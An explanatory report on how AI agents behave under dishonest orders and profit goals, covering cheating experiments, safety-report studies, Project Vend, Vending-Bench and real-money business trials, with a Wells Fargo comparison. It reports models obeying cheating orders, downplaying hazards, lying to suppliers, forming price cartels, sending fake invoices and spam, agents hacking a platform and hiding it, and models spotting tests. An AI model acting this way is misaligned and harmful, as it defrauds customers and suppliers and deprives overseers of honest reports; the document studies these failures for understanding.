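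| Task | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Die roll | 42% | 93% |
| Tax game | 26% | 61% |

Three other models behaved similarly in a further die-roll test. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of such instructions, and Meta's Llama 3.3 complied with 79%. The wording of the instructions does not explain the gap between people and models, because many people also refused instructions written for a machine, and GPT-4 also obeyed those written for a person.

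Köbis and colleagues report that, when given a dishonest order in the tax game, people and GPT-4 each declared the full income 35% of the time. But people were much more likely to follow the order only in part. They declared some of the income in another 39% of cases, compared with 4% for GPT-4.

Refusal matters more when a scheme needs many participants. Suppose a fraud needs ten clerks to take part, and each decides independently at the die-roll rates. The chance that all ten comply is 0.42¹⁰, or about 1 in 5,900, if they are people, and 0.93¹⁰, or 48%, if they are AI agents. Copies of one model are likely to decide alike, which would raise the AI agents' chance of all complying.

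People do not decide independently either, and refusing cost them little in these experiments. A human agent could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what the writer wanted. If the writer wanted ten sixes, an honest agent matched only the two sixes the die had shown and lost 40 cents. The researchers paid for only one of each agent's four instructions, chosen at random, so the expected cost of refusing was about 10 cents. The agents also had no manager watching them and did not risk losing a job.

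### What happened when researchers forbade cheating

Köbis and colleagues also tried to make the models refuse, using three warnings: a general reminder that dishonesty is wrong, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and an outright ban on misreporting. They placed each warning either in the system prompt (the standing instructions a company writes for a model) or at the end of the user's message.

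The ban worked best at the end of the user's message. It reduced the odds of compliance (the chance that a model complies divided by the chance that it does not) by more than 99% in the die-roll task and by 94% in the tax game. With any of the other five combinations, GPT-4 usually stopped cheating on the die rolls, but the three newer models usually kept cheating.

This shows that the models' obedience was not fixed, but a ban on cheating is hard to apply. It has to name the particular kind of cheating, so somebody must foresee it. The ban also worked best in the message written by the person who wanted to cheat, and Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that this person is unlikely to add it.

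All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so their exact rates are a poor guide to the models companies use now. The study also doesn't suggest that the problem fades as models improve, since the oldest of the four responded best to the warnings.

### A profit instruction and ambiguous safety reports

Most employers ask their staff for profit without ordering them to cheat, and leave them to decide what that goal justifies. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested this kind of instruction on eight models, most of them from 2025 and each from a different developer.

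Every model played a financial assistant at a fictional maker of cleaning products with annual revenue of $85 million. It read one of three reports, each containing a possible safety problem and a colleague's reassuring explanation. In the first, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, and the safety co-ordinator pointed out that the number was still below a reporting threshold. In the second, a night shift had many more near-accidents than other shifts, which a manager put down to better reporting. In the third, an eye-irritation score fell on the border between two legal categories, and an expert argued for the one with the weaker warning label.

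So's experiment had 3,600 trials. In 1,200 of them, the model received no objective beyond its role and the company's policies. In another 1,200, its instructions also included a short paragraph that made profitability its main objective and asked it not to escalate routine matters or miss serious ones. Adding this paragraph raised the share of judgements that dismissed the risk by 6.8 percentage points and cut recommendations to alert the board from 74.4% to 60.5%. The board would therefore have received about 167 fewer warnings from the same documents.

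In the remaining trials, the paragraph also listed the downsides of needless warnings and of missed hazards. This weakened the effect but did not eliminate it. Models recommended alerting the board 66% of the time.

More than 99% of the models' written reasoning acknowledged the risk, with or without the profit instruction, but the instruction changed how the reasoning used financial arguments. Without it, 56% of the reasoning used them to support caution, for example that an investigation would cost less than a lawsuit, and 24% used them to dismiss the concern. With the instruction, the figures were 46% and 36%. A model's written reasoning is not always a faithful record of how it reached its answer, but the evidence that recommendations fell does not depend on that reasoning.

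In a separate study of 3,240 trials on four models, So tested whether any firm objective would have the same effect. The profit objective alone raised risk-dismissing judgements by 8.3 points, and objectives of growth or efficiency raised them by 9.7. A safety objective changed them by 0.6 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Combining profit with safety still raised them by 6.4 points, but this narrowly missed statistical significance. With 360 trials for each objective, small differences between objectives mean little.

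To the objection that the models were just following instructions, So replies that a company asking for profit does not want its assistant to hide hazards, and that the main instruction explicitly warned against missing them. This is fair, but a competent reviewer could reasonably have decided these cases either way. When the danger was plain, such as an immediate fire hazard, every model reported it whatever its objective. The experiment therefore shows that a profit instruction can bias a model's judgement, which is a much less serious failing than obeying an order to cheat.

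So's study also had no human comparison group. Two people checked a sample of the scoring, but nobody gave the same reports to human managers with and without a profit instruction. Psychologists have known for decades that people find reasons for conclusions they want to reach, so the instruction might have shifted human managers' conclusions as much as the models', or more.

### Sales quotas at Wells Fargo

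Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States, shows how employees can behave when refusing an instruction has serious consequences for them. For years it pressed its branches to sell more products to existing customers, with a goal of eight per household. Managers tracked sales closely, and employees who missed their quotas risked dismissal. Investors also watched the average number of products per household as a sign of growth.

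Many employees met their quotas by opening accounts customers had not asked for. Some forged signatures or entered false email addresses so customers would not find out. Others moved customers' money into the new accounts to make them look active. In 2017 the bank estimated that staff had opened up to 3.5 million potentially unauthorised accounts between January 2009 and September 2016. The estimate was deliberately broad and included some genuine accounts that customers had never used. It comes to about 35 accounts for each of roughly 100,000 branch jobs, or between four and five a year.

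The bank's rules and ethics training forbade all this, so its staff had both a goal and a prohibition, much like the models in the die-roll experiments. The prohibition was weaker than the quota because a manager would certainly notice a missed quota but might never notice a fake account. Honest employees were also more likely to fall short and leave, so the remaining staff were more willing to cheat.

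Firing people for cheating did not solve the problem, because their replacements faced the same quota. The bank fired about 5,300 people for it over five years, or about 1% of its branch staff each year. John Stumpf, the chief executive, took the low rate as a sign that almost everyone else behaved properly.

Some employees did resist. In 2004 the bank's own investigators warned that cases of faked sales had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 that year. They recommended that the bank consider reducing or abolishing its sales goals, but the bank kept the goals for another 12 years. Several employees who called the bank's ethics line said they lost their jobs soon afterwards. In 2017 the US Labor Department ordered the bank to rehire a manager it had dismissed after he reported suspected fraud, and to pay him about $5.4 million. The bank said it would contest the order.

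Internal warnings achieved little, as with the officials who objected to Robodebt, but employees could also talk to outsiders. In December 2013 the Los Angeles Times reported on the quotas and fake accounts, based on interviews with current and former staff. The city sued the bank in 2015, and in September 2016 the city and two federal regulators imposed $185 million in penalties. Stumpf resigned the next month, and the bank ended its sales quotas for branch staff.

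In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing, a restriction that lasted until 2025. In 2020 the bank paid $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations. Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branches, pleaded guilty in 2023 to obstructing a bank examination and received three years' probation.

This record makes it hard to treat human employees as a reliable safeguard. The 58% of people who did not fully obey a dishonest instruction in the die-roll task gave up only a few cents, while a bank clerk who refused to cheat could lose their salary. The bank's managers also filtered bad news, much as So's models did. The board did not learn that the bank had fired about 5,300 people until the regulators announced the penalties.

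But the scheme depended on thousands of people, and some of them talked. AI agents opening the same accounts might have left a more complete electronic record, which Köbis and colleagues mention as a possible advantage of delegating to machines. Somebody would still have needed access to the record and a reason to check it. On the other hand, an AI agent has no salary to lose, so the threat that pushed many of the bank's employees to cheat would not work on it.

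### Choosing a model that refuses

An employer cannot know in advance how job applicants will behave under pressure, or put the same person through the same week twice with different orders. Both are easy with a language model. By So's estimate, repeating the main experiment from scratch would cost about $123. If a model fails, the developer can train it differently or the customer can buy another.

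The differences between So's eight models support this argument. The table shows how much the main profit instruction changed the share of risk-dismissing judgements.

| Model | Developer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 20.7 points more |
| Grok 3 Mini | xAI | over 15 points more |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | about 12 points more |
| Seed 1.6 and ERNIE 4.5 | ByteDance and Baidu | affected mainly when the instruction also listed costs |
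| Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 | Alibaba, Google and Anthropic | almost none |

A company worried about this problem could have removed most of it by replacing o4-mini with Claude Haiku 4.5. Having o4-mini reason for longer before answering might also have worked. In So's small follow-up test, that reduced the effect from about 20 points to 3, but the result is tentative because there were only ten trials for each combination of model and settings. Wells Fargo had no comparable way to replace 100,000 employees with people who would ignore a quota.

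The spread also makes the average of 6.8 points depend heavily on which models So included. The results are better evidence that models differ than of how a typical model behaves.

A test can only protect against the failings it measures. In the trials about near-accidents on the night shift, the profit instruction raised risk-dismissing judgements by just one point but cut recommendations to alert the board by 10.5 points. A company that checked only the judgements would have seen no problem. A good result with one model may not hold for another. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted So's profit instruction, while its older Claude 3.5 Sonnet had obeyed almost every order to cheat on die rolls. A model may also behave better in a test than at work if it can tell the two apart.

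Developers have begun to write down what they want their models to refuse. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for the models it builds itself. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the code should guide model development from 2027. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

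BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that models would have to count any breach of the code as a failure, which is meant to stop them from going to dangerous lengths to finish a job. The incentive at Wells Fargo was the reverse, because employees there feared failing the task most. As an example of the danger with AI, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, cited about 700 OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July and at times tried to hide what they had done.

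Microsoft had not yet trained any model on the code when it published the draft, so nobody could test whether the rule works. Wells Fargo also had a written code, but it was ineffective because a reward conflicted with it. The same could happen to a model if its training rewards finished tasks more reliably than it penalises broken rules.

### Who decides what a model refuses

If people can choose how readily a model refuses, the protection its refusals provide depends on who those people are and what they want. At least three parties influence this: the developer that trains the model, the company that writes its standing instructions and the person who uses it.

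The last two may want a model that obeys. In another experiment, Köbis and colleagues let participants choose an agent after seeing its past die-roll reports. Participants preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. A business could similarly run So's test on several models and buy the one that troubles the board least. Employers also select compliant staff, as Wells Fargo did through its quotas, but this takes years of hiring and firing.

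Some customers would prefer a model that refuses. A bank that has paid more than $3 billion in penalties has good reason to want software that will not open fake accounts. But this demand exists because of regulators and courts, so it is likely to be weak where the harm is legal or the victims cannot sue.

The developer has the most control, because it sets what the model does before any customer gives the model an instruction. Microsoft consulted experts before writing its code and gave the public six weeks to comment, but the company decides what the code says. BNN Bloomberg reports that Microsoft planned to use the code for training after the comment period. Other developers make their own choices, and anyone with enough skill can retrain a model released for download, including to stop it refusing requests.

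Microsoft's draft also requires its models never to resist correction or shutdown. A model could still decline a task and then accept being shut down, just as a clerk can refuse to forge a signature and leave quietly when fired. There are good reasons for the rule, since a model that resisted its developer because of a mistaken belief could do great damage.

A model's refusal is easier to undo than a person's. A bank that dismisses an honest clerk for refusing has to hire someone else, who might also refuse, and the clerk can go to a newspaper. A developer that dislikes a refusal can retrain the model, and every copy of the new version will then comply. If the developer, or a government that controls it, wants the harmful thing done, the model will refuse only until it is retrained, unless someone outside has the power to inspect the change and forbid it.

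## Businesses run by AI agents

The experiments on dishonest orders and profit instructions tested models on single tasks. Since 2025, researchers have also put AI agents in charge of whole businesses. The goal is still profit, but software does the work of the manager, the buyer and the sales staff.

### A shop in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI systems, let the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payments. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, looked for suppliers online and answered customers on the office chat system. It was instructed to make a profit and told that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Andon Labs employees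 restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and, without telling the agent, also acted as its wholesaler.

The shop lost money, largely because the agent was too generous. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days. An employee's joking request for a tungsten cube started a fashion for them, and the agent bought a large batch of metal cubes and sold them at a loss, causing the steepest fall in the shop's value. The agent also failed to act when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, replying only that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that held the same drink for free.

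The agent also made stranger mistakes. For a time it told customers to send money to an account that did not exist. On 31 March it reported a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and when a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It then sent alarmed emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes recorded an imaginary meeting that explained the episode as an April Fool's joke, after which it went back to normal. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode.

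A model will not necessarily pursue a written objective. Claude had a profit target but gave things away to customers. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests.

Andon Labs wrote in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly stepped in to help.

### An AI manager for an AI shopkeeper

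A follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes a second phase with newer versions of Claude. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records on customers and use a web browser to compare suppliers' prices. Anthropic also made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, which was one of the most effective changes. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

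Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and decided on financial requests. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But Seymour approved 89% of requests for lenient treatment, tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money despite its chief executive. Both agents ran on the same model, so Seymour had many of the same blind spots as Claudius.

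Anthropic's staff caught several errors that neither agent noticed. The agents were about to fix the price of a January delivery of onions when an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. Claudius tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage. During a vote on what to call the AI chief executive, an employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for that name, and then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius announced that Mihir had become chief executive, and the project's overseers had to take control back.

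Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal test the system. The reporters persuaded the agent to give away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt (Slashdot, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*, 2026). One reporter used forged board documents to convince the agents that Seymour had lost its authority. A human manager might also fall for a forgery, but would probably have called a board member first.

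### A simulated year of trading

Tests in a real shop are slow and hard to repeat, so Andon Labs also runs simulations. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) describes the original version, in which models ran a simulated vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that failed. In some, the model forgot its orders or misread delivery schedules, and in some it went into a "meltdown" loop from which it rarely recovered.

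Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, which gives a model $500 and one simulated year. The model pays $2 a day for the machine's location, and the run ends early if it misses the payment for more than ten days in a row. The model finds suppliers, haggles with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Sales vary with price, weather, season and the day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat, others go out of business, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. According to the instructions, the only measure of success is the bank balance at the end of the year.

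In a competitive version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can trade and co-operate, but each gets its own score.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares five models from the single-player test and describes how they behaved.

| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
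| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods without paying |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Joined or proposed price cartels in every arena game |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion |

Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, and the best balance is about a quarter of that. But the models are cheap to run. A simulated year with GPT-6 Sol costs $104 in fees, far less than a human manager's wages.

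### Lies to suppliers and price-fixing

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for each soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had requested and failed to get. The competing supplier matched the false price. In another run, the model took the prices it had paid, cut each by about a fifth and presented the results as a former distributor's prices.

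These lies were profitable and hard for the supplier to check. Exaggeration is common in human bargaining too, so the lies are less alarming than the price-fixing, which is a crime in many countries. When sellers in the same place agree on a price, customers lose the protection of competition.

According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 recognised at one point that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. It later proposed similar arrangements anyway, in which rivals would split up the products or agree on minimum prices. It also broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi, and paid only $8.54 in refunds across six arena games. An earlier model, Fable 5, formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. Fable 5 also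 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

GPT-6 Astra's result shows that a model can earn the most without lying. Within the Claude family, however, models that behaved better have tended to earn less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels and made less money than its predecessors, and Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5. The models differ in other ways, so honesty may not be why they earned less. Still, a business owner who compared only the balances would have chosen Opus 5 over Opus 5.5.

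Simulated suppliers lose nothing when a model cheats them, and some models can detect that they are in a test. Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details of the benchmark's published design, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on the November results. The model treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as a test question, placed only small orders and finished twelfth. Suspecting a test does not always improve a model's behaviour, because the model may treat the simulation as a game and cheat more freely.

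### Real money and real strangers

Some agents have cheated outside a simulation. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a 72-hour trial in which each of seven models received $300, an unlocked computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it. It then used the payment company Stripe to bill strangers $12,431 for work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses from job seekers on the forum Hacker News and sent them spam. Most of the agents were asleep most of the time, one of them for more than 40 hours straight. The seven agents together cost nearly $3,200 and earned nothing.

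The fake invoices are a clear example of proxy failure. The target was money received, and an invoice can bring in money even if no one has done any work. The fraud was also crude, and the strangers could defeat it by not paying.

In the newest trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents invent a business and run it with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the rules. Three models each started five businesses on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 per business and no human help. Each business had a bank account, a debit card and a website. The agents could create more agents but could not send unsolicited messages, and they had to make refunds easy and deliver within 24 hours.

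| Model | Sales by its five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, though few human start-ups make a profit in their first three days either. Astra, the least active agent, came first because it spent little, including just $65 per business on advertising. An agent that did nothing would have beaten it. Profit over three days is therefore a poor measure of whether an agent can build a business.

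Agents also run physical businesses. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traces how the office experiment led to AI-run shops and cafés within a year. In Stockholm, Andon Labs leased a café and gave an agent called Mona a budget and full authority over operations. *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (PYMNTS, 2026) gives a cheerful account of the first two weeks, when the novelty may have attracted customers. An AI-run shop in San Francisco was doing badly by September. According to Slashdot's headline, it had no customers and nothing useful to sell, and was losing money fast.

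These are probably the closest thing so far to real companies run mainly by agents. People still do the physical work, and the agents' record suggests that competition will not force human managers out of shops and cafés soon. But scores in simulations have risen quickly, with the best Vending-Bench 2 balance growing by about $822 a month on Andon Labs' trend line.

### When every employee is a copy

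Project Vend's second phase had three agents: Claudius, Seymour and Clothius. Clothius designed custom clothing and other merchandise. A large firm would need many more agents, and they might influence one another, as Claudius and Seymour did in their all-night exchanges.

One danger is that cheating spreads among staff, and how far it spreads depends partly on how much they differ. Suppose a firm has ten human workers and one of them cheats. Two others will cheat once they have seen one person do it, and a fourth will join in after seeing three. The other six won't cheat until they have seen at least five do it, so the cheating stops at four workers.

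Suppose all ten are copies of one model in similar circumstances, and one of them cheats. If a copy needs to see only one other copy cheat before it does the same, all ten end up cheating. If it needs to see five, the other nine stay honest. A uniform staff can therefore be much better or much worse than a mixed one, depending on the model.

After the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic warned that agents built on similar models might go wrong for similar reasons and cause cascading problems across an economy. Seymour Cash is a small example. A firm that uses an AI auditor to supervise AI clerks gains much less if the auditor makes the same mistakes as the clerks.

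Uniformity also makes correction faster. Opus 5 joined price cartels in all six of its arena games, while its successor considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. Customers who switched to the successor replaced all their agents at once. But a new version can spread worse behavior just as quickly. GPT-6 Astra never lied, while GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers.

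A firm could use models from several developers, so that one might catch another's honest mistakes. This is less reliable against collusion, because models from different developers have also made deals with each other in the arena.

### Whether a company can have no human members

Delaware, where many large American corporations are incorporated, requires directors to be human, and British law requires every company to have at least one human director. But a firm could follow these rules and still let AI agents make every decision and have one person approve them all without independent thought. That person might be liable for neglecting their duties.

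American limited liability companies are more flexible because their founders write most of the internal rules. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that a founder could set up such a company, bind it by contract to follow a computer program's decisions and then resign, leaving it with no human members. Many state laws dissolve a company that has had no members for about 90 days, but Bayern argues that in some states the founder's agreement can override this. Other scholars doubt that courts would accept the arrangement. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has warned that such companies would suit criminals because there would be nobody to imprison.

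### Companies that AI systems run and people own

In *How to Count AIs* (March 2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose a new legal form for AI-run businesses. They start from the difficulty of working out which agent did what. In their opening story, someone asks an AI assistant to improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' agents. Months later, investigators find that the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one was responsible.

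One proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp". AI systems would run it, but identifiable people would have to own it. It could hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. The owner would give an AI manager a secure digital certificate, and the manager could pass limited permissions to other agents. Without permission derived from this certificate, no agent could legally act for the company. Every valid action would therefore be traceable to a company and its owner, who could be held responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

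Arbel and colleagues argue that suing owners is not enough, because owners will often not know what their agents are doing. The A-corp would also hold the money and computing power that its agents need to achieve their goals, whatever those goals are, so the agents would have a reason to avoid fines even if they did not care about the law.

Arbel and colleagues argue that AI managers would share control of a company only with agents whose goals matched theirs, since any others might waste or steal its resources. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money and close. They expect the surviving A-corps to have consistent goals, which would give courts a stable target for penalties.

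The threat of a penalty deters a company only if it has enough to lose. Suppose a fraud would earn an A-corp $10,000, and a court would catch it half the time and order it to pay $30,000. The expected penalty is $15,000, so the fraud is unprofitable. If the company has only $4,000 left when the court rules, the expected penalty falls to $2,000 and the fraud becomes profitable. The agent that sent $12,431 in fake invoices had started with $300. A-corps would probably need minimum assets or compulsory insurance for penalties to deter them.

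The proposal strengthens outside correction by giving plaintiffs a company to sue and courts assets to seize. But it puts more resources under the control of AI systems, and Arbel and colleagues discuss AI oligarchy and gradual disempowerment among the objections to the proposal. An A-corp could outbid people for energy, land and computing power without breaking any law, so courts would have no grounds to fine it.

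Selecting agents for a shared purpose would make an A-corp more responsive to penalties, but it would also make insiders less likely to expose its wrongdoing. Members of a human firm have aims of their own, and some refuse orders or talk to reporters. An A-corp's managers would have every reason to remove agents that did the same.

One reply is that agents already spend money on their owners' behalf, so refusing to create A-corps would not keep resources away from agents and might only make those resources harder to trace. This reply is persuasive if the law requires all independent agents to work through A-corps. Arbel and colleagues do not expect voluntary adoption to be enough. If registration were optional, operators with something to hide would not register, while everyone else's agents would gain a new way to build up property.

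### Who could close the businesses

People kept the final say in the real-money trials. In Project Vend's second phase, the agent could not make payments itself and had to ask a person before buying anything. Bottleneck Labs cancelled all the fake invoices and disabled the accounts its agents had used. Andon Labs signed the café's lease and risked its own money in the businesses it started. When agents lost money or misbehaved, the people running the experiments could end them without losing much.

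The trials show how agents treat suppliers, customers and strangers when told to make money, and how easily customers can mislead them. They do not test whether people could regain control of a firm that no longer needed their money or labour. Testing that would require an AI-run business that covered its own costs and whose owners relied on its profits, because the owners would then lose their income if they closed it.
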